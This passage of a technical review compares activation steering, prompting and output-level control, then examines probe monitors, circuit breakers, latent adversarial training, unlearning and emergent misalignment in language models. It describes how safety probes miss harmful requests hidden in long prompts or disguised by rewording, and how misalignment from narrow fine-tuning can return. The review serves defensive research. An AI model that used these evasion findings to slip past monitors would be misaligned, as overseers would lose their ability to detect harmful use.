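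The choice of layers can also limit damage. Dang and Ngo steered only at layers where the two groups fell on opposite sides of zero along the chosen direction, and they used a rotation that preserved the hidden state's length. Scores on five general benchmarks stayed close to the unsteered models' scores, and removing either part of the method made results much worse.

None of these experiments compared steering results with prompt entropy or intrinsic dimension at the steered layer. The closest measurements are the separation of the two groups, which Braun and colleagues calculated at layer 13, and alignment, which Robertson and colleagues calculated at every layer. Both describe how consistently a model represents one behaviour. A layer could score well on either while keeping all the information about the prompt's wording, as long as the wording did not change the direction of the difference.

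## Middle-layer steering compared with prompts and output-level control

Claim 4 is that interventions in the middle layers are more robust than those at the input or the output. On inputs like those the methods were fitted on, a prompt usually beats a difference-in-means vector, and the steering methods that match prompts do so by acting in every layer. Few experiments test the separate question of whether steering loses less effectiveness than a prompt when the inputs change.

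### Prompts against steering vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making Gemma-2 models include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description, and the researchers placed it before the user's question.

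Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five questions, then tested the best strength on five other questions.

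| Method | 2B, 38% depth | 2B, 77% depth | 9B, 48% depth | 9B, 74% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Prompts aren't applied at a particular layer, but their scores vary because each layer was tested with a different list of concepts. For each model, prompts scored about the same on both lists, while both kinds of vector scored lower at the later layer. This supports steering near the middle rather than late. Even at the better layer, the difference-in-means vector scored less than half as high as a prompt.

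Some of the gap depends on how well researchers set up each method. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features, averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with more supervision in *Steering LLMs?*, sparse autoencoders came close to a fine-tuning method that had averaged 0.615.

The choice of concepts may also have favoured prompts. A classifier that only counted words detected the concepts almost as well as the best probes, so most of them could be identified from the words alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept labels lean towards particular tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. If middle layers represent meaning better than wording, steering them should work better for abstract goals than for the concepts tested.

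Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how abstract the goal was. A general goal might be to express autonomy, a more specific one to express it through self-directed choice, and an exact one to use the word "self-authored". They also tuned steering strength on separate questions. These are the combined scores, out of 4, for personality goals in Gemma-2-9B:

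| Method | General goal | Manner of expression | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference in means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

For general goals, the difference in means matched this prompt, as it did in the other two models. Adding three examples put the prompt ahead in those two. Refusing harmful requests is a fairly general goal, so the developer's vector may be more competitive than the AxBench scores suggest. Training recovered much of the loss on exact words in Gemma, though less in the other models, so where the vector acts doesn't fully explain that failure.

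### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt also changes the hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change by running the same answer through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracting the hidden states token by token. With an instruction to be sycophantic, Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states changed a lot at some tokens and almost not at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token.

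They therefore trained an intervention whose strength depends on the hidden state:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to apply it. If w·h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the first token's hidden state moves by 2αz and the second's doesn't move. Training brings the steered hidden states as close as possible to the prompted ones, using only answers in which the prompt worked.

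The main test steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the trait appeared, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
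| Imitation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Steering at one layer to imitate the prompt had roughly twice the effect of steering with the difference in means, but still less than the prompt itself. Steering at all layers closed the gap, even with fixed vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, earlier work had found the chosen single layers most effective, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain why single-layer steering fell short in those two models.

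The all-layer version with varying strength also beat prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 in the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 in the larger, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the questions. A more capable model wrote the training answers for this test, which may have given the trained method an advantage over the prompt.

On formatting instructions, the best steering method outperformed the prompt in two of four models and did worse in the other two. The largest gap was in Gemma-2-9B, where the prompt succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. A single vector for "use sections" can't specify details that some instructions include, such as the number of sections. Combining a prompt with single-layer steering raised success to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

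Prompts also affect the middle layers, so their effectiveness is weak evidence against intervening there. It is stronger evidence against relying on a single steering vector at one layer.

### Prompts and steering on common tasks

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, compared prompting with several steering methods on five tasks: following instructions, using tools, mathematical reasoning, shortening reasoning, and recognizing unsafe actions. They tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and did not include any output-level method.

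For instruction following, they computed each vector from 100 questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then added it while the model answered new questions without the instruction. An answer had to satisfy the constraint, be coherent and address the question. The success rates for Qwen3-8B were:

| Constraint | No intervention | Prompt | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
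| All lowercase | 0% | 97.5% | 85% |
| One sentence | 0% | 94% | 67% |
| No commas | 0% | 95% | 29% |
| End with a question | 16% | 94% | 9% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 97.5% | 0% |

Steering worked best for lowercase, even though it is a very superficial property. This is probably because lowercase applies to every token, as the vector does, whereas a closing sentence has to appear once and in the right place. The best layer in Qwen also varied by property, from a quarter of the way through the model for ending with a question to three quarters for lowercase.

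Cai and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength for each constraint using the same 200 questions on which they report results. This favours steering, so the large advantage for prompting still holds. But it makes small advantages for steering harder to trust, including those on the safety task, where they also reported results for the different settings directly on the test data.

On that task, a model had to label an agent's proposed command safe or unsafe, given the preceding steps. The best steering method scored higher than prompting in Qwen (48.3% against 46.9%) and Gemma (51.1% against 48.9%), but lower in Llama (46.1% against 51.1%). Always answering "safe" would have scored 65%, 86% and 75% respectively, but would have missed every unsafe command. With every method, Qwen and Gemma labelled all commands from harmful tasks unsafe, even harmless ones such as listing files, instead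 of judging each command individually.

Cai and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a prompt can beat a vector. Later tokens can read the prompt through attention at every layer. For one token and one layer, they divide the prompt's effect on a target score into two parts:

total gain = gain from the changed hidden state + Σ Dₖ

Dₖ is what layer k adds from the prompted context, summed over the remaining layers. A vector added only at layer k provides just the first part of this sum, although the developer can choose a better direction than the one the prompt produces.

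If the prompt already moves the hidden state in the best direction, choosing another change of the same size or smaller can improve the score by at most

M²B³ / (2H)

where B is the size of the change, H is the slope of the score in that direction and M limits its curvature. With B = 1, H = 2 and M = 0.4, the limit is 0.04, compared with a gain of about 2 from the change itself. The prompt then wins if the later layers add more than 0.04 by reading it. The result doesn't cover vectors added at every generated token, as in the experiments, and Cai and colleagues do not present it as a confirmed explanation of the gap.

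A steered token can also influence later ones through attention. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect and did less harm to general abilities. Some of the damage in other comparisons may therefore come from steering for longer than necessary.

### Changing the output scores

An output-level method adjusts the next-token scores just before the model picks a token. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its odds by e^δ. At δ = 1.5 the odds rise about 4.5 times, so if the method raises the score of only one token, and that token had a probability of 10%, its probability rises to 33%.

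An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, choose which tokens to favour by counting words in labelled texts. A token's score is

(log-odds in target texts − log-odds in other texts) / standard error

A word that appears 300 times in 100,000 words of polite text and 100 times in 100,000 words of other text has a score of about 9.5. With counts of 3 and 1, the ratio is the same, but the score is only about 0.95 because there is less evidence. At each step, the method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the scores of the 50 that are most typical of the target texts.

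They tested this on rewriting news articles for three reading levels, controlling the politeness of requests and controlling toxicity. Besides prompting, the baselines were GeDi and DExperts, which also adjust output scores but need extra trained language models. The accuracies below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the first two tasks:

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
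| Prompt | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| Word statistics | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

Accuracy depended on the word statistics in the table. When the target was elementary text, using the table for advanced texts cut accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%.

These results are weak evidence about prompting in a deployed assistant, because An and colleagues used base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The toxicity score is also a misleading measure of safety, because it counts toxic text as a success when toxic text is the target. The prompted model produced toxic text only 0.5% of the time in that case, which is a failure by this score but a result a safety developer would welcome. An and colleagues did not include a comparison with steering vectors.

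### What an output-level method can express

A table of word statistics gives each token one score, whatever the context. The toxicity table lists "black" and "women" as typical of toxic text, alongside actual insults, so steering away from toxicity can make those words less likely in harmless sentences. The scores also don't depend on whether a request is harmful, so raising the score of "Sorry" would increase refusals of harmless questions as well, unless a separate classifier controlled when to raise it.

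One well-chosen token can still change a whole answer, because the model reads it at every later step. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a vector at a single layer to improve mathematical reasoning. At the last layer, such a vector h + v becomes, apart from a normalization step,

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

so it amounts to adding a fixed number to each token's score. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training. The vector mostly made answers start with "To", and simply adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of its gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. A vector one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector in Qwen, partly by promoting words for steps in a calculation.

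These limits come from using a fixed adjustment. Any change inside the network affects the text only through the next-token scores, so adjusting those scores afresh at each step could in principle have the same effect, but the right adjustment is hard to compute. According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), some earlier methods use an extra model to estimate whether the finished text will have the wanted property.

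*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) avoids the extra model by comparing one model's scores under two system prompts. A single number controls how strongly the model follows the desired prompt. This method has an advantage over a list of English refusal words because the model computes the scores for the language it is answering in.

Output-level methods act after every layer has finished, so they can't damage earlier computation within the same step. Damage can begin at the next step, when the chosen token becomes part of the model's input. An and colleagues found that raising δ above 1.5 reduced accuracy, which they attribute to favoured tokens fitting the context less well.

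### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers need to tune each method on data they don't use for the final test. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found that the effect of steering rises with strength and then falls. A badly chosen strength can therefore make a good vector look useless, and choosing the strength on the test questions overstates how well the vector works. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength for each input, so the rule for choosing it is part of the method. The wording of prompts needs comparable tuning.

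The methods should also be compared at settings that reduce fluency and ability equally. A combined score doesn't ensure this. On AxBench, an answer that expresses the concept weakly but is fully relevant can score the same as one that expresses it strongly but is only partly relevant. For refusals, the developer could set every method to refuse the same small share of harmless questions.

Finally, each method should face the same shifted inputs with its settings frozen. Tan and colleagues and Gadgil and colleagues tested steering under changed instructions, but did not test prompting as a rival method. The comparisons between methods meet the conditions as follows:

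| Comparison | Where the methods act | Tuned on separate data | Matched cost | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Input, inside | Yes, for steering strength | No, combined score | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Input, inside | Yes, for steering strength | No, combined score | No |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, personas | Input, inside | Partly, on other traits | Yes, for coherence | No |
| An and colleagues | Input, output | Partly, δ carried over from reading level | No | Free continuation, without baselines |
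| Cai and colleagues, instructions | Input, inside | No | No | No |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics | Input, inside | Yes | No | Yes, on 70 problems |

The mathematics test has the cleanest design for measuring transfer. Cai and colleagues built the vectors from 160 problems in one collection, chose the settings on 60 others and tested on the remaining 280. They then applied the same settings to 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition and 30 from AIME 2024. With difference-in-means steering, the three models solved 24, 12 and 5 of the AMC problems, compared with 23, 9 and 3 with prompting. On the AIME problems, they solved 3, 3 and 0 with steering and 6, 2 and 0 with prompting. These differences are too small to show which method transfers better. The new problems also differ in content and difficulty, so the test doesn't show what happens when only the wording or language changes.

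Steering has a clearer advantage under deliberate attack. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) introduces RePS, which trains an intervention to promote or suppress a concept. When the goal was suppression, attacks written into the prompt defeated instructions but not the trained interventions. This supports claim 4 for one kind of change in the input. A user can contradict a system prompt in text, but a change to the hidden states isn't an instruction that the user can tell the model to ignore. The result doesn't show that compression is responsible, or that an untrained difference-in-means vector would resist the same attacks.

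None of these studies compares all three methods on translated or paraphrased requests. The developer could prepare a refusal vector, a system prompt and an output-level method in English, tune each to refuse 1% of harmless English questions, and then test all three unchanged in Bashkir and Tajik. The results should include how much harm remains with each method, as well as the change from English.

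## Monitoring and safety training at intermediate layers

Developers also use hidden states to detect harmful requests while a model runs, and to control what a model learns during training. Google and Anthropic monitor production models with probes, and have published tests of how well the probes work on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have tested the training methods mostly against deliberate attacks, so it is less clear how models trained this way would handle Tajik prompts or paraphrases.

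### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer, halfway through the model. The task is hard because such requests resemble legitimate questions from security staff, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

The training data contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The test data included more conversations that start harmlessly and gradually become malicious, and very long prompts in which a harmful request appears alongside whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

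The simplest probe gives each token's hidden state h a linear score and averages the scores over all n tokens:

score = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ) / n

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose every harmful token scores 10 and every other token −1. A prompt with 10 harmful tokens and 40 others averages 1.2, which is above a threshold of zero. With 990 others, the average is −0.89 and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens in its average, but the other tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that take a maximum. The one they selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result.

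The probes were compared with Gemini models prompted to classify the same text. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
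| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The two linear probes read the same layer and had the same training. They differ only in how they combine token scores at test time, yet the first missed 99% of long attacks and the second, which takes the maximum score, missed under 2%. The layer therefore represented these requests in a usable form, though the first probe's result alone might have suggested that the layer was a poor choice. Taking the maximum also produces more false positives, because a long prompt has more passages that could look suspicious. The second probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about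 security, compared with 8% for the first.

The selected probe, which reads a middle layer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, missed the same share of short attacks, which makes it easier to compare how they handle distribution shift. The probe did better on long prompts and worse on multi-turn conversations, though the margins of error were wide. Part of Flash's multi-turn advantage comes from flagging more conversations overall, since it flagged 20% of the harmless ones and the probe flagged 11%.

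Kramár and colleagues conclude that distribution shift remains hard for both probes and language-model classifiers, and that broad generalization requires both a suitable probe design and varied training data. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its weighted error to 2.38%, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The best approach combined the probe with Flash. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts that the probe classified with the least confidence gave a lower error than using either alone.

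### One layer or all of them

Unlike Kramár and colleagues, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared layers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes an Anthropic system for detecting exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They joined the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also gave most weight to the tokens where the probe predicted harm most strongly, because training would otherwise penalize the probe for treating the innocent start of a harmful conversation as innocent.

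The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to get past the safeguards, none of whom had contributed to the training data. When each probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe that read all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

If a single middle layer separated harmful meaning from everything else, adding other layers should have helped little, so the result counts against the idea of one best layer for monitoring. It does not show that each layer contains different information, since each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer before. Later layers may represent the same information in a form that suits a linear probe better, or repeat it with different errors. For example, suppose two layers each represent harmfulness as +1 or −1 plus independent noise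 with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on either layer alone misclassifies 16% of inputs, while a probe on their average misclassifies 8%.

The probe did almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The probe and the classifier also agreed less in how they ranked the exchanges than two text classifiers did. So hidden states appear to provide a useful second signal, which is a weaker claim than that they are more robust than text. Anthropic's production system uses both a probe and a text classifier. Over a month, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

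### Frozen probes on new vocabulary

A more controlled test of shift uses an artificial memory task. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models eight pairs of words, each linking an entity to an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. When the model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its hidden states identified the right action with an average accuracy 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight actions.

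They used this to predict errors. If p is the probe's confidence in its own answer, the score is

c = p if the probe and the model agree, and c = −p if they disagree

The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar prompts, the method that reads hidden states had an AUROC 0.079 higher, on average across 16 models, than a baseline that reads only the output. The baseline uses the gap between the model's two highest output scores as a measure of the model's confidence.

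Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes of six models and changed one part of the task at a time: the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The probes' advantage averaged 0.100 across the three shifts, compared with 0.120 for the same six models on the original task, and was positive for every model under each shift. When two parts changed at once, the advantage averaged about 0.07 and became negative in one model.

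This is some of the most direct evidence for claim 4 under natural shift, but the baseline was weak. The shift test left out the entropy of the output probabilities, which, on familiar prompts, predicted errors about as well as the probe score did. An advantage over the model's confidence also doesn't show how accurate either method remained under shift. The results don't favour the middle layers either, since the best layer for the probe ranged from 49% to 92% relative depth and changed between repeated runs in 10 of the 16 models.

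### Removing a direction during training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples are consistent with both a model that only writes insecure code and a model that is malicious in general, so they don't determine which one the developer will get.

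Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, influences this outcome without changing the training data. It removes chosen directions from the hidden states while the model trains. For a direction v of length 1, the removal is

h ← h − (h·v)v

In the earlier example, a hidden state was (s, bw), with meaning in the first coordinate and wording in the second. Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (s, 0). Training can then no longer use wording to reduce errors, even if wording predicts the labels well. This method deliberately does what a middle layer is assumed to have already done in the compression argument, but someone has to identify the unwanted direction first.

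*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that models trained this way learned to write insecure code without becoming more broadly misaligned. The method also made models less sensitive to spurious cues, features that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. Both results concern generalization beyond the training examples, and the second resembles the developer's problem with wording.

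A related method had less lasting success. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) finds a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. The redundancy across features and layers that helps the all-layer probe may also let misalignment get around a block on a few fixed features.

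A much simpler alternative intervenes at the input. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out when the model is in use. The model then associates the bad behaviour with the prompt, and emergent misalignment is substantially lower. However, in a small experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the prompts that gave the best protection were also the strongest triggers for misalignment when reused later. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites findings that even a paraphrase of the prompt can bring the misalignment back.

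A fix that looks complete on ordinary questions can fail when the questions are worded more like the training data. *Conditional misalignment* did not cover methods that change hidden states during training, and developers should test those methods with such questions too. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), no method has yet prevented emergent misalignment robustly without considerable downsides.

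### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are an earlier way of training on hidden states. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that ordinary refusal training leaves harmful hidden states intact, so the model can still reach them once a prompt gets past the refusal. They fine-tuned models so that harmful text would produce hidden states unrelated to the original ones. For harmful text, the training loss is

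max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original hidden states)

For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the new and original states, so training keeps the new states close to the original ones. If a harmful text originally produced the state (3, 1), moving it to (−1, 3) reduces the loss to zero because the two states are at right angles. Each harmful state only has to move away from its own original direction, unlike with a steering vector, which pushes all inputs in one shared direction.

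Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B, about 31% and 63% of the way through the model. Their ablations varied the loss and the training data but not the layers, so the results don't show that these depths are best.

They expect the method to resist new prompts because the hidden states that produce a harmful answer do not depend on how someone obtained it. Compression is not needed to explain this, though it sounds like claim 2. Many of their training examples leave out the harmful request and keep only the harmful answer, so the wording of the request has little influence on what the model learns. A paraphrased request that leads to the same answer therefore meets the same defence, but a request in Tajik usually leads to an answer in Tajik, which is different text.

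Compliance with harmful requests, averaged over ten test conditions, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of general ability. In the condition that used multiple languages, compliance fell from 34.1% to 7.3% in Mistral and from 19.3% to 3.5% in Llama. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against adversarial prompts did better on this condition, at 4.7%, although it did much worse on average and had lost more general ability. So training on hidden states did not beat training on inputs in the test most like the developer's.

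Transfer between topics was weaker. When Zou and colleagues trained on one of six categories of harm and tested on the others, success depended largely on how similar the categories were. Broad categories transferred better than narrow ones such as cybercrime. This agrees with the limit Ahuja and colleagues derived, that bottlenecks can protect against new values of misleading features but not against new kinds of meaning.

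Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train probes that stop the answer when they detect harm. The probes read layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama. At similar rates of unnecessary refusal, Mistral's average compliance over five conditions fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers, which change the hidden states, worked better than the probes, which only read them, though the difference from the neural network probe was small.

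### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely even when something disturbs its hidden states. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) said they used it because they expected hidden states to represent features more abstractly than the input does, so that training there would remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly.

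Each training step has two parts. The first looks for a small change δ to the prompt's hidden states that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

choose δ to minimize loss(h + δ, harmful answer), with the length of δ at most ε

The second part updates the model's weights to minimize loss(h + δ, harmless answer), so that the model gives the harmless answer despite the disturbance δ. A single disturbance may have the same effect as many different prompts, including ones nobody has written. Some disturbances may correspond to no possible prompt, in which case the model is learning to resist something that cannot happen through text.

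Although the method relies on abstraction, disturbing several layers typically gave better results than disturbing a single layer, even a middle one. Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers, which in the main tests were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also used the method at several points, disturbing the input embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24.

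In Llama-3-8B, six kinds of harmful prompt succeeded 19.6% of the time on average before training and 6.0% after refusal training. The rate fell to 1.8% when Sheshadri and colleagues also disturbed the input embeddings and hidden layers during training. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In Llama-2-7B, they also tested disturbing the embeddings alone. Disturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best average robustness and took about the same training compute. This supports disturbing the hidden layers in addition to the embeddings, but they did not test disturbing the hidden layers alone.

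Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. Latent adversarial training also removed these more effectively than the standard method alone, without knowledge of the trigger. Here the method does seem to help with inputs that the developers could not have included in training.

### Unlearning and the choice of layer

Some developers want a model to lose dangerous knowledge altogether. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions for measuring such knowledge, along with a way to remove it. An early version moved the hidden states for hazardous text towards those of a prompt describing a novice. Its successor, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction u instead and minimizes

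‖h(hazardous text) − cu‖² + α‖h(other text) − h_original(other text)‖²

The first term pushes hidden states for hazardous text toward a random vector of length c. The second, weighted by α, keeps other hidden states close to their original values. Training computes this loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it. *The WMDP Benchmark* justifies this choice by noting that it was sufficient and saves memory.

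In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU at each layer from 3 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers. A developer would want to see the same experiment for every method here. At layer 7, the usual choice, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, near the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards, which seems to count against using the middle layers.

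The explanation, however, is the constant c, which Dang and colleagues had kept at 6.5 throughout. In the early layers, hidden states were shorter than this, and training stretched them towards the target. From layer 11 onwards, they were already longer than 6.5, their lengths did not change during training, and the loss never settled. Dang and colleagues therefore set the target to five times each hidden state's original length.

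With this change, unlearning worked at most layers. The early layers had done better mainly because the fixed target suited their scale, so the original ablation provides little evidence about where a model represents meaning. As with the averaging probe on long prompts, another part of the method caused the apparent layer effect.

Later work has not agreed on a layer:

- *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) selected layer 3 of Llama-3-8B, after finding that most settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model.
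- *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared layers 11, 22 and 33. The first two worked much better than the last, and it recommends the middle one because results there depended least on c.
- *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still uses layer 7 for every method it tests.
- *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the layers to update and the coefficient c separately.

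### Natural shift and deliberate attack

Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and cite work arguing that this may be impossible. Probes may still be useful for paraphrases, translations or long conversations.

A failure rate that is acceptable under natural distribution shift can be far too high under attack. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of missing each rewording of a request, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 300 rewordings has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once, and can then share the one that worked.

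Good results against attacks do not guarantee good results under natural shift either. The selected Gemini probe missed 8.6% of plain short attacks, 2.4% of similar requests disguised with publicly known techniques, and 42.5% of requests disguised by a language model. None of these rates predicts how many Tajik prompts the probe would miss, so the developer would have to test those separately.
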